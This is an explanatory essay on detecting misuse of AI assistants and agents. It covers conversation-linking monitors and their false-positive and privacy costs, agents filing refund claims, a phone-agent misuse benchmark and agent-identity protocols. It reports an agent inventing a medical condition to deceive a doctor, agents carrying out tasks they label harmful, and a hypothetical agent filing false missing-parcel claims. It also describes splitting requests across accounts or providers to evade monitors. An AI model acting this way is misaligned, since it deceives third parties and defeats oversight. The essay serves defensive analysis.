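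These results provide weaker evidence about requests that are each truly harmless on their own. A monitor with no memory reached an AUC of 0.90, so many transcripts must have contained an action that looked suspicious by itself. Each transcript is also a single conversation, so Pramod and colleagues didn't test whether a monitor can connect conversations held weeks apart. An AI model wrote nearly all of the agents' side of the transcripts.

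### From test sets to real traffic

Apparently, half of the cases in Magnet's test were harmful. Suppose that in real traffic only one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and that a monitor has 95% recall and the 10% false positive rate that Pramod and colleagues allow. Out of a million conversations, it would flag 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 99,990 innocent ones. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, would be about 0.1%. Magnet flagged about 3.6% of innocent cases, and if only one case in 10,000 were harmful, its precision would fall from 95% to about 0.2%.

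For half of the flags to be correct at 95% recall, the false positive rate would have to be just under 0.01%, about a thousand times lower than the benchmark allows. None of these tests included enough innocent cases to demonstrate that. Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor's rate is below 0.01% would require about 30,000 innocent cases with no false alarms. Magnet's test had about 168, and Pramod and colleagues had 583 for spread-out requests.

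Commonwealth Bank faced an even lower base rate, but most of the pairs at the top of its ranked list were abusive. An AI provider could rank its users in the same way and review as many as its staff can handle. This limits how many innocent people staff investigate, but it leaves recall unknown, as it did at the bank.

A high AUC doesn't guarantee a good review queue. At an AUC of 0.95, an average of 5% of innocent users score above a given harmful user, which is 50,000 in a million. The queue's quality depends on whether at least some harmful users score above practically everyone else, and AUC hardly measures that. Ties are another problem, because monitors that grade from 1 to 10 can give many innocent conversations the top grade. If 1% of a million users tie for first place, choosing 50 of those 10,000 for review is close to random.

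Reviewers must also be able to recognize the harm when they open a case, as the bank's specialists could. A reviewer looking into a suspected romance scammer may find 200 polite translations and still not know whether the user is a scammer. Ranking should therefore work best for harms that leave recognizable evidence when the requests are read together, such as a fake login page and an email that links to it.

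### The privacy cost of linking conversations

Linking conversations is useful because together they reveal more about a user than they do separately, but this is equally true for innocent users. Someone might ask about a rash in March, sick leave in April and divorce lawyers in May. A file linking the three describes the person's private life in a way no single conversation does. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor is "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". In the example above, the monitor would also flag more than 1,000 innocent conversations for every harmful one it caught.

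A provider could respond by keeping the records only briefly. This limits what a leak, a court order or a curious employee could expose, and it stops old requests from counting against the innocent web developer. But the provider would no longer see the whole of a project that takes longer than the retention period. The studies don't show how much detection a provider would lose by keeping records for, say, 30 days instead of a year.

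A provider could also keep summaries instead of transcripts. Anthropic applies the same access rules to its summaries as to the original text. This is right, because a clear note about what somebody was trying to do can reveal more than the conversation itself. Its reviewers also need the originals to check the summaries. Magnet's inventory could work with far less stored text, since a provider could delete the conversations once it had marked the components. But then a reviewer couldn't tell whether a login page was for a real client, and a wrongly accused user would have no original text to cite in their defence.

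Providers can also promise that people will read only the cases above a threshold. This protects most users from human readers, though software still scans everything they write. The protection depends on the false positive rate. At 10%, anyone who uses an assistant every day gets little protection.

These measures work better in combination. A provider could delete most text quickly, keep short inventories that expire, and hold the originals only for the few cases near the top of the queue. Even so, the case for linking requests is much stronger for weapons than for everyday fraud, because weapons can do enormous harm and need distinctive components. To detect fraud, a provider would have to keep files on a vast number of people and look for patterns that many honest businesses share.

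### Several accounts and several providers

Every method that tracks a user assumes that the provider knows which requests come from the same person. Brown and colleagues note that opening many accounts takes effort and may itself look unusual, and that stronger identity or payment checks would make it harder. Such checks inconvenience everyone, including people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

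Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment method, device or network address, much as shopping platforms use graphs of shared traits to find groups. This again risks combining people who only share a home or office. An inventory that combines everyone on a university's network would fill up quickly.

A monitor can also look for similar activity across accounts without first identifying their owners. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues explain that a judge reading one record at a time misses violations that appear only across many records, but that simply having an AI agent search a large collection doesn't scale well. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that monitoring groups of users detects attacks spread over several accounts, partly because attackers reuse variants of the same approach.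 This advantage shrinks as innocent traffic grows very large, and the biggest providers have the most of it.

Using several companies' assistants is easier still. Suppose a harmful project needs four components, and each provider flags a user who has three. Someone who gets two from one company and two from another stays below the threshold at both. Adam Redmon's retailers likewise each saw only their own share of his refund claims.

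If the companies pooled their users' inventories, they could see all four components, but they would also build a joint record of what millions of people ask. If they shared only the flags, innocent people might lose access to every company's service at once, because at a precision of 0.1%, 999 of every 1,000 flagged users would be innocent. Sharing confirmed cases is much safer, and a lead from Meta has already helped OpenAI find an account, but this works only after one company has recognized the abuse by itself.

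Arrangements between providers don't cover models that people run on their own computers. The two models without safety training in Mai and colleagues' test were free for anyone to download, and a person who runs one at home leaves no record with any company.

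## When an AI agent uses other companies' features

A person who misuses an AI assistant still has to send the messages or file the claims themselves. An AI agent can do this for them through other companies' features, such as a shop's refund form or a social network's message box. The agent's provider and the other company then each hold only part of the evidence of misuse.

### Cheaper claims and fewer clues

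Claims used to take effort, which limited how many people made. Suppose a customer has a one-in-four chance of winning a refund, and claiming it would take 15 minutes that she values at $5. The claim is worth making only if the refund is over $20. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (Sun, Chen et al., 2026) tested AI agents that operate a phone, and each task cost about $0.21 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that price, the claim is worth making if the refund is over 84 cents. The merchant's cost of contesting it stays the same, unless the merchant uses AI too.

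Speed is no longer a reliable sign that an account is automated. The researchers took an average of 78 seconds to do a task by hand, while the Claude agent took 229 seconds. A rule like WhatsApp's, which catches accounts that send 100 messages in 15 seconds, would not catch it. But the agent could finish about 377 tasks by running for 24 hours, roughly what a person could do in an eight-hour day, so daily totals and hours of activity are still useful clues.

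Other signs disappear as well. An agent that runs in the customer's own browser uses her device, network and account, so a check for unfamiliar devices finds nothing. The agent may never hesitate or mistype, but that doesn't indicate misuse, because honest customers' agents behave the same way. On phones, an agent that taps the screen doesn't leave the technical traces that websites usually use to recognize automated browsers.

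Agents could also make innocent people look coordinated. If 500 strangers ask the same agent to find cheap milk, it may send them all to the same offer on the same morning, and a graph-based detector like Meituan's could wrongly flag them as recruited customers.

### A refund on every eligible order

Suppose Dana, who placed 60 orders at 15 shops in the past year, tells an agent to seek a refund on every eligible one. The agent reads her receipts and each shop's policy, and finds three late deliveries that qualify for a shipping refund, four unworn items still within the return period, and a lamp she had already reported as cracked. It files eight truthful claims in an afternoon. Then it finds six parcels that the carrier delivered without a signature, and reports them as missing.

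| | AI provider | Merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's instruction | Sees it | Doesn't see it |
| Claims at the other 14 shops | Sees them | Doesn't see them |
| Dana's earlier orders and claims at this shop | Sees only what the agent opens | Sees them |
| That software filed the claim | Sees it | Sees it only if the agent identifies itself |
| Whether the shop paid | Sees it only if the agent checks | Sees it |
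| Whether the parcel reached Dana | Doesn't see it | Doesn't see it |
| Whether Dana believes what the agent wrote | Doesn't see it | Doesn't see it |

The provider's column is realistic for agents that work from pictures of the screen. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), a law firm's summary of a lawsuit, the assistant in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back. Claude's computer use feature also interprets what is on the screen, according to Anthropic's *What personal data will be processed by Computer use?* A provider may not keep or examine everything it receives.

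The provider of an agent can therefore learn much more than the provider of a chatbot. No retailer could see all of Adam Redmon's false claims. If an agent had filed them, its provider would have had a record of them all, though it still wouldn't have known which parcels had arrived.

Advocacy becomes abuse when the agent has no reason to believe its claims, regardless of how many it makes. A shop that promises to refund late shipping owes the money even if every customer asks and the shop had expected few to. Dana's agent commits abuse when it reports six parcels missing without any reason to think they are. The provider has a good chance of catching this, because its records contain the instruction, the delivery pages and the claims.

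A harder case is Dana's agent politely asking for a goodwill credit on all 60 orders. Every message is truthful, and no rule forbids the requests. But if thousands of agents do the same, they cause permitted harm, because the shop has to pay people to answer them or stop giving credits to anyone.

### What phone agents did when asked

Agents sometimes invent facts to finish a task. Sun, Chen and colleagues had several agents shop for dangerous goods. Asked to buy a product that required a prescription, Claude Opus 4.8 made up a medical condition without being told to, persuaded an online doctor to prescribe the product, and paid for it.

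Apart from that case study, the researchers based their main tests on six laws and regulations and 34 official or press disclosures of real violations. They wrote 144 tasks by hand, each matched to the rule it would break. An AI model then adapted the tasks to 27 Chinese apps, and 1,381 versions remained after a manual review, in six categories and 34 subcategories. The instructions were plain requests with no tricks to get around a model's safety training.

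The team tested nine agents at three levels:

- **One step.** The agent received the instruction and a picture of the phone's home screen. The researchers recorded whether it refused at once, for all 1,381 versions.
- **A recorded run.** The agent worked through stored screenshots of 144 tasks and had to choose the recorded action at every step.
- **A real phone.** Five agents attempted 50 tasks in live apps. A person approved each action and stopped the final harmful one, such as posting an insult.

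Separately, the researchers asked six of the agents whether each of the 144 tasks was harmful. The table leaves out the ninth agent, a smaller version of GUI-Owl, which never refused.

| Agent | Refused at first step | Called harmful when asked | Completed recorded run | Completed on phone | Refused on phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.9% | 96.5% | 6.3% | 6% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.9% | – | 34.0% | – | – |
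| Seed-2.0-Pro | 7.5% | 82.6% | 27.1% | 78% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4% | – | 39.6% | 86% | 14% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 2.2% | 93.1% | 53.5% | – | – |
| AutoGLM-Phone | 0% | 60.4% | 29.9% | 96% | 0% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 0% | 68.8% | 48.6% | 78% | 0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0% | 64.6% | 33.3% | – | – |

The paper's headline figure is an average completion rate of 68.8% on real phones, but GPT-5.4 completed only three of the 50 tasks, while the other four agents averaged 84.5%. The recorded runs understate what agents can do because they allow only one route to the goal. In 113 of 250 comparisons, the agent succeeded on the phone but failed the recorded version without refusing.

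Agents were least likely to refuse the harms that look most ordinary. At the first step, Gemini refused 7.2% of the harassment tasks and 1.4% of the fraud tasks. It also completed 52% of the recorded fraud tasks, compared with 39.6% overall, because many of these tasks consisted of sending a message or posting contact details. Most agents were least successful at fake reviews and mass reporting, mainly because these involve complicated menus, an obstacle that will shrink as agents improve.

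The study's numbers are hard to apply elsewhere for two reasons. First, it defines misuse by Chinese rules, so about 12% of the original tasks involve "social polarization", which includes posting views against marriage or showing off wealth. Not everyone would consider it a failure for an agent to agree to post such views. Second, for bulk tasks, such as reporting a rival many times, it counted two actions as success. The researchers conclude that small open models may be ready for large-scale misuse, but they didn't test them at that scale. Because they stopped the final actions, the apps also had little chance to detect and ban the accounts.

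### Knowing that a task is harmful and doing it anyway

Qwen3.5-Plus labeled 93.1% of the tasks harmful when asked, but refused only 2.2% at the first step. Part of the gap may arise because asking whether a task is harmful invites suspicion. Seed-2.0-Pro also labeled 15% of harmless tasks harmful. But the three smallest models in that comparison labeled no harmless tasks harmful, and they labeled at least 60% of the misuse harmful while refusing none of it.

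To look for a cause, the researchers found neurons in two open models that were more active for harmful questions than for harmless ones. These neurons were much less active when the model had to carry out a harmful task than when it had to judge the same task. Boosting them raised GUI-Owl's refusal rate from zero to about 65% and slightly reduced its success on ordinary tasks. This suggests the neurons help cause refusals.

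Checking each request with a separate model was simpler. A very small model flagged all 144 harmful tasks, but it also flagged 11% of the harmless ones. That is too many for a provider to refuse, although it could ask the user a question first. Having the agent reflect on its own output raised Seed-2.0-Pro's refusal rate from 8.3% to 95.1% but made tasks take about 2.7 times as long. None of these defenses works against a person who downloads an open model and runs it without them.

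### Harm that appears only in the total

Reading one request at a time also misses harm that comes entirely from repetition. One "like" on a video is harmless, but thousands can make an unpopular seller look trusted. Anthropic targets this kind of harm with hierarchical summaries, condensing single interactions and then examining hundreds of them together.

When Anthropic launched computer use in October 2024, it also had classifiers that scored each interaction separately. Sumers and colleagues explain why adding up such scores isn't enough. If an agent clicks on 300 advertisements and the classifier correctly scores each click as zero, the total is still zero. Short notes on each interaction do show the pattern, provided they record that the agent opened a page and clicked an advertisement. Anthropic's reviewers judged 98% of such notes complete enough.

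The team also compared the system's harm ratings with reviewers' decisions. Reviewers opened the underlying interactions only if the report already looked worrying, so the comparison can't show how many click farms the reports missed. Even a perfect report may not be enough to distinguish a click farm from a page test. The advertising network knows who earned money from the clicks but can't read the instruction.

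By February 2025, Anthropic had found nothing worse than advertising spam. This doesn't conflict with the phone study, because Anthropic was observing what users tried, while the researchers were testing what agents would agree to do. But agents were much less capable in early 2025, so Anthropic's finding is weak evidence about how people use them now.

### What a merchant can learn about an agent

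Browsers and bots have long named themselves in a line of text called a user-agent string, which anyone can fake. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft internet standard by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, propose a signature instead:

1. The agent's provider publishes a public key at a web address.
2. The agent signs its requests with the matching private key and includes the address.
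3. The website fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.

A site can then recognize the same agent on its next visit and allow, limit or block it. The signature doesn't show who runs the agent, whether it is benign or which person is using it. An operator with a bad record can also move to a new address. Meunier and Major accept this because their protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests."

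Card networks are adding information about the purchase. Visa (2025) introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol, which builds on the same kind of signature. Merchants can check an agent against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes a single record of who authorized the agent, what they told it to do and what it bought. Each party gets only the parts of the record it needs, to protect privacy, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google*.

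| Method | What the merchant learns | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | The name the software gives | Whether the name is true |
| Signed request | That the sender controls a key published at a known address | Who the user is and what they want |
| Visa's protocol | That Visa approved the agent, that it intends to browse or buy, and whether the customer already has an account | Whether a later refund claim is honest |
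| Mastercard's record | That the cardholder gave the agent certain instructions for this purchase | Whether the goods arrived |

Signed requests could cover any use of a website, but the two card-network schemes concern purchases. They would give a shop little information about Dana's missing parcels, but are more useful when a customer denies authorizing a payment. Card issuers usually refund the customer first and can then pass the loss to the merchant, unless the merchant proves that the customer approved the payment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) asks how a merchant can prove this when an agent made the payment.

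Customers who regret a purchase can now also blame the agent, and that claim is hard to check. American Express has promised to cover mistaken purchases by registered agents, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. A record of a customer's instructions can prove a mistake if she asked for brown boots and the agent bought black ones, but if she asked for "nice boots" and regrets the purchase, nobody can tell from the record whether the agent erred or she changed her mind. Visa's rules of October 24, 2026, added duties for companies that run agents, but in November the card networks still had no separate rules for disputes over agents' purchases, as Chargeflow (2026), which sells dispute software, noted.

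### Bans and the Amazon lawsuit

Some platforms try to keep unapproved agents out. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has barred "buy-for-me agents, LLM-driven bots" and anything else that tries to order without human review, unless eBay permits it. Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* prints the old and new wording side by side. The old wording already covered all "automated means", so the change mostly made the rule clearer. eBay can enforce the rule only against agents it recognizes, and agents that identify themselves are easy to block, so a ban gives an advantage to agents that don't identify themselves.

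Amazon faced this problem with Comet, Perplexity's assistant. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. A federal appeals court lifted the injunction on August 4, finding that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. In September the court rejected another Amazon attempt to block Comet, MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

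The ruling covers only "access" under the hacking laws at issue, so a shop may still be able to sue over a broken contract or some other harm. It also doesn't require agents to identify themselves. Wilson Sonsini concludes that AI companies should avoid connecting their own servers directly to other companies' websites. That is sensible legal advice, but it favors agents that work through the customer's own browser, and merchants find those agents especially hard to tell apart from the customer.

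### The case against suspecting every agent

A customer's use of an agent is weak evidence of dishonesty. Suppose 1% of a shop's customers abuse refunds, and 20% of those abusers use agents, compared with 10% of honest customers. A customer who uses an agent then has about a 2% chance of being an abuser, up from 1%. Banning agents would inconvenience 10% of the shop's honest customers and leave 80% of the abusers unaffected.

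Older fraud systems already block legitimate purchases by agents because they treat unusual devices and shopping patterns as suspicious, according to The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine. Platforms also have commercial reasons to exclude agents. eBay's aims included protecting its revenue as well as its human shoppers' experience, according to *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist* (Mingas, 2026).

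Perplexity told the appeals court that a Comet user visiting Amazon is like anyone visiting it with Apple's Safari browser. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* reports that Perplexity also argued Amazon had shown no lost sales or unhappy customers from eight months of agent shopping. That argument helps Perplexity on sales, but neither sales nor customer satisfaction would reveal a false refund claim. EFF, a digital rights group, agreed with the court that users operate the tool.

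Amazon argued that website owners should set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents may enter their secure systems", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. The comparison with Safari fails in one respect, because an agent can make up a medical condition to complete an order and a browser can't. Shops therefore have good reason to ask agents to identify themselves and to check the agents' claims. But few agents will identify themselves to a shop that responds by blocking them.

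## Foreseeing abuse before launch and responding after it

The detectors described so far all work on features that people already use. Before releasing a feature, a company can also ask how somebody might use it to do harm. Banks could have asked this about the 280-character payment description, which let anyone who knew a person's phone number send that person a message.

### Abuse cases

Software designers often plan a system by writing use cases, short accounts of how a person interacts with it, such as a customer checking a balance at a cash machine. In *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*, McDermott and Fox (1999) proposed also writing abuse cases, which describe complete interactions that harm the system, its users or anyone else with a stake in it.

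McDermott and Fox count an interaction as an abuse case only if it ends in actual harm. An intruder learning a secret key doesn't qualify unless he goes on to do harm with it, such as by posting it on a public website. Under this rule, designers have to name who gets hurt and how.

Designers build the list in four steps:

1. They list everyone who interacts with the system, add a malicious version of anyone who might misuse it, and then add outsiders.
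2. They describe each malicious actor's resources, skills and long-term aims.
3. They name the harmful interactions that each one could carry out, and fill in the details as the design develops.
4. They check that every case ends in harm, that no critical case is missing, and that the list includes abuses needing as little privilege as possible.

McDermott and Fox use the example of an online laboratory where students practice computer security. They pair the ordinary "Student" with a "Malicious Student", who might copy another student's solution.

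The instruction to look for the least privilege is the most useful part for feature abuse, where the abuser needs only an ordinary account. McDermott and Fox described their experience with the method as limited. They explain how to build a list of abuses but offer little evidence of how complete it will be.

### Abusers who use only the normal interface

Many domestic abusers have no special access or skill. For *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues worked with five New York City centers that help survivors. They held 11 focus groups with 39 survivors and interviewed 50 professionals, including social workers, lawyers and police officers. They asked the survivors which devices they used, how technology had come up in the abusive relationship and how they had defended themselves. From about 1,000 pages of transcripts, the team identified 27 kinds of attack.

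Most of the attacks were technically simple. An abuser might pay for the victim's phone plan and read her call history on the bill, guess the answers to her security questions, or track her with a service meant for finding lost phones. The researchers call such an abuser a "UI-bound adversary", someone who has logged in to the victim's device or account and can do only what the ordinary user interface allows. Passwords offer little protection because the abuser may know the password, own the account or force the victim to let him in.

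Sending harassing messages was even easier, since abusers could use their own accounts. One participant spoke of "upwards of 200 text messages a day". An attorney described threats in coded language that an outsider wouldn't recognize. Ordinary features sometimes made the harassment worse. One abuser harassed his victim more because WhatsApp showed him that she had read his messages.

All the survivors were women, and all but one had stopped living with the abuser. The researchers counted how many participants raised each subject, so their figures don't measure how common it is among victims. Designers can still learn what to look for without knowing how common each problem is.

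Freed and colleagues propose that engineers examine every new feature from an abuser's point of view. Their example is an app that displays the user's recent locations on its opening page. A jealous partner would value that display far more than most users do, so most users would lose little if it were removed. The same reasoning helps less with messaging, because a harasser wants the same function as everyone else.

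Later work supports the focus on simple methods. In *Spy-oT*, Turk and Hutchings (2025) asked people to explore internet-connected household devices and find ways to misuse them. Participants with very different levels of technical expertise all concentrated on non-technical attacks. In *Threat Me Right*, Turk, Talas and Hutchings (2025) argue that existing tools for listing threats work better for technical systems than for threats between people.

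Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist of the U.S. Federal Trade Commission, wanted the whole industry to test its products for potential abuse, as he said in *Abusability Testing* (2019), a talk at a security conference. In a Wired article that MacSurfer reprinted, he compared abuse with hacking, which software companies had also neglected until they began hiring people to attack their own products. He wanted companies to classify past abuses and to bring in outsiders, including academics and science fiction writers, to predict new ones.

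His examples of success are weak evidence that prediction works. WhatsApp's limits on mass forwarding show that a company can reduce abuse without weakening its encryption or closing the service, but WhatsApp introduced them only after people had used forwarding to spread false news and calls for violence in India and Brazil.

### Applying the methods to an assistant that sends messages

Suppose a company plans an assistant that drafts messages and sends them from the user's own email account and phone number. A user could tell it to chase everyone who hasn't paid for a group trip, and it would find the people, write to each one and follow up. Phone automation apps already do simpler things, such as saving a note whenever an email arrives from a particular sender. Zhang, Chung and colleagues warn in *Abusability of Automation Apps in Intimate Partner Violence* that those apps also give abusive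 partners new opportunities.

The company can take the ordinary user, write three malicious versions and ask the same questions about each:

| | Harassing a former partner | Starting a romance scam | Overwhelming a small public office |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one message looks like | A wish that she is well | A friendly remark about a hobby | A courteous request for information |
| Who gains | The sender, who wants her attention or her fear | The scammer | A campaigner who wants to tie up the staff |
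| Who is harmed | The recipient | Recipients who later send money | The staff, and people whose requests have to wait |
| What repetition does | Turns contact into intimidation | Finds the few people who will respond | Creates all of the harm |
| Which signal would show it | Many messages to one person who doesn't answer, or who has asked the sender to stop | Similar openings to many strangers, then long conversations with a few | Many requests to one address |
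| Who could complain | The recipient, if she feels safe doing so | The victim, usually after losing money | The office, if it realizes that software wrote the requests |

The new feature makes the most difference when a task is repetitive. Writing 200 messages by hand would take a user more than three hours at one minute each, but the assistant can write them all from one instruction.

The assistant sends the messages, so the company can see who receives them and may see the replies. It could therefore score each pair of sender and recipient, as Commonwealth Bank does. A reply asking the sender to stop is a much clearer sign of harassment than anything in his polite messages.

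Complaints are a weak point in the design, because the recipient isn't a customer and may not know which company made the assistant. Soltani saw a related legal problem, which is that people with no relationship to a company can't accuse it of deceiving them. The company could add a reporting link to every message the assistant sends, but this would reveal that the user had help, which an honest person with a disability might prefer to keep private.

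A link could also put the recipient at risk. An attorney told Freed and colleagues about a survivor who put up with harassment because she thought reporting it would put her in more danger. The company should therefore avoid warning the user minutes after a complaint, when he could easily guess who made it. Slupska (2021), in *Security Through Care*, objects more broadly to advice that leaves survivors to protect themselves, because such advice risks adding "safety work" to lives that are already hard.

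The company can spare recipients some of this work by acting on what it sees itself. For example, the assistant could stop writing messages to a person after five have gone unanswered, leaving the user to write the sixth without its help. A freelancer chasing an unpaid invoice would run into this limit too. Writing the abuse cases before launch gives the company time to decide how to handle cases like hers.

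### The misuses OpenAI expected and the ones it met

OpenAI opened GPT-3, a language model, to outside developers in June 2020. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company's rules and detection first targeted the risks that research had suggested, such as misleading political content and malicious software.

OpenAI later stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It hadn't anticipated some of these uses, and others were more common than it had expected.

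Abuse cases can help a company that never thought of medical spam, but a company that thought of it and dismissed it needs an estimate of how often it would happen, which abuse cases don't provide.

As an early protection, OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's output because it worried about long misleading articles, which people had written by hand in past influence campaigns. In a pilot study, the limit had little effect on violations. OpenAI came to think that short posts that spread or draw attention to misleading content might be the greater danger.

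OpenAI published no counts of each kind of misuse, so outsiders can't tell how far off its expectations were. It also knew only about the misuse it had detected. It caught clumsy medical spam but might have missed a skilled influence campaign.

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a broader comparison. It compares the risks in descriptions that developers publish with their models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, with 967 risks from researchers' frameworks and 869 incidents from a database of news reports. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of the incidents, but both developers and researchers gave them too little attention. Developers wrote more about technical limitations and bias, and researchers wrote more about governance and effects on society.

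Many developers hadn't tried to foresee any risks. Of the risk sections in 64,116 model descriptions, about 85% contained no substantive information, and most of those were still the blank template.

The comparison is a harsh test of foresight, though, because Rao and colleagues removed duplicates from the developers' list, while the incident database counts each fraud separately. A thousand similar warnings about fraud could shrink to a few entries, so having few entries doesn't mean that the developers expected little fraud.

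Incident records are useful for testing predictions only if the predicted harms have already happened fairly often. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report from November, found strong evidence of cyberattacks and fraud in incident records, but its evidence on catastrophic risks came mainly from capability tests and expert judgment.

### Forecasting rare behavior from small tests

A developer can also try to calculate how often its model will misbehave. Tests before release may involve a thousand requests, while the released product may receive billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to estimate the rare misbehavior that such small tests miss.

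Their method relies on the elicitation probability, the chance that a model's answer to a particular request will show a chosen behavior. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in 1,000 tries, the probability is 0.1%. A developer who tries the request once will almost certainly see a refusal and not learn that the model sometimes complies.

Much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. The team therefore estimates the probability that only one request in *n* reaches. It converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

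score = −log(−log *p*)

For the riskiest requests, the scores tend to follow a straight line:

log(1/*n*) = *a* × score + *b*

The researchers find *a* and *b* by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test. They then extend the line to a larger *n* and convert the score back into a probability.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a probability of 1 in 10⁸, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10⁶. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. The straight line implies that it falls by another quarter each time the number of requests grows tenfold:

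| Requests | Probability for the riskiest request | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 | Forecast |

(Repeated sampling can't easily measure probabilities this small. In most experiments, the team used the probability that the model itself assigned to a particular harmful sentence or keyword.)

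The total risk can be high even when no single request is very risky. If each of a million requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing harmful behavior, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the team used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000.

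But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If the 72% covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3,000. The method still did better than a simpler statistical one, whose average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk less often, 34% of the time compared with 72% for the simpler method.

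The team never forecast more than a thousandfold increase in requests. It also assumed that later requests would resemble the test requests, although people who misuse a model adapt to its refusals.

For feature abuse, the method's main limitation is that someone has to name a harm and write a test that marks whether each answer shows it. This is possible for weapon instructions, but a scammer may ask only for a friendly remark about golf, which an assistant will write nearly every time. The elicitation probability is close to 1 for honest users and scammers alike, so forecasting it isn't useful. The unknown is how many of those users are scammers, which can't be estimated from a model's answers.

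*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) has since compared forecasts with real use. The researchers simulated conversations to predict how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would show 20 kinds of misbehavior. They fixed their main predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. A predicted rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean a true rate from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 2,000, so the predictions are accurate enough to distinguish a rare problem from a common one.

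An AI model graded both the simulated and the real conversations. If the grader overlooked some kind of misbehavior in both, the forecast could look accurate while both rates were too low. The 20 categories concern the model's conduct, so a polite translation for a scammer would probably not count. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a newer test of methods for generating likely examples of rare behavior, likewise starts from a behavior the developer has already chosen.

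### Choosing among several responses

Companies can't foresee every abuse, so they also need good ways to respond. A company can use a detector's score to find accounts that look suspicious, but it must still decide whether to warn, limit or ban them. Wilson and colleagues at Meta built Predictive Response Optimization to make that choice. They used it on Instagram and Facebook against scraping, the automated copying of information about users.

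The system works in a cycle:

1. For each possible action, it predicts how much abuse and how much innocent activity will follow. It learns this from what happened after Meta took the same action on similar accounts.
2. It multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and chooses the action with the best total.
3. It adjusts the weights to keep the predicted costs within limits that the company sets, using a sample of accounts from the previous day.
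4. It keeps exploring, by sometimes choosing an action whose effects it is unsure of, and it retrains every day on the results.

The message-sending assistant can serve as an example. Suppose its maker has two types of suspicious account. Type A accounts are new and write mostly to strangers. Type B accounts are years old and write to many members of the same club. The table gives the average predictions per account for the next two weeks:

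| Action | Type A: harmful messages sent | Type A: honest messages lost | Type B: harmful messages sent | Type B: honest messages lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Warning | 150 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Daily limit | 40 | 5 | 2 | 30 |
| Suspension | 0 | 20 | 0 | 100 |

If the company considers a lost honest message as bad as a harmful one, it should suspend type A accounts (a total of 20) and warn type B accounts (a total of 5). If it considers a lost message three times as bad, it should limit type A and still warn type B. At ten times as bad, it should limit type A and leave type B alone. Somebody at the company has to decide how much an honest message is worth, because that can't be calculated from these numbers.

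### Why abuse fell 59% on Instagram and 4.5% on Facebook

Meta tested the system in 2023 on accounts that its classifiers had flagged with at least 90% precision. It randomly assigned half of them to a control group, in which hand-written rules determined the response.

| Over two weeks | Instagram | Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts in both groups | About 1,092,000 | About 990,000 |
| Scraping per account, hand-written rules | 16,700 | 3,540 |
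| Scraping per account, new system | 6,830 | 3,380 |
| Change in scraping | −59% | −4.5% |
| Change in days active | +1.4% | −0.4%, which could be chance |

(The scraping figures count requests, weighted by how much information about users each one obtained.)

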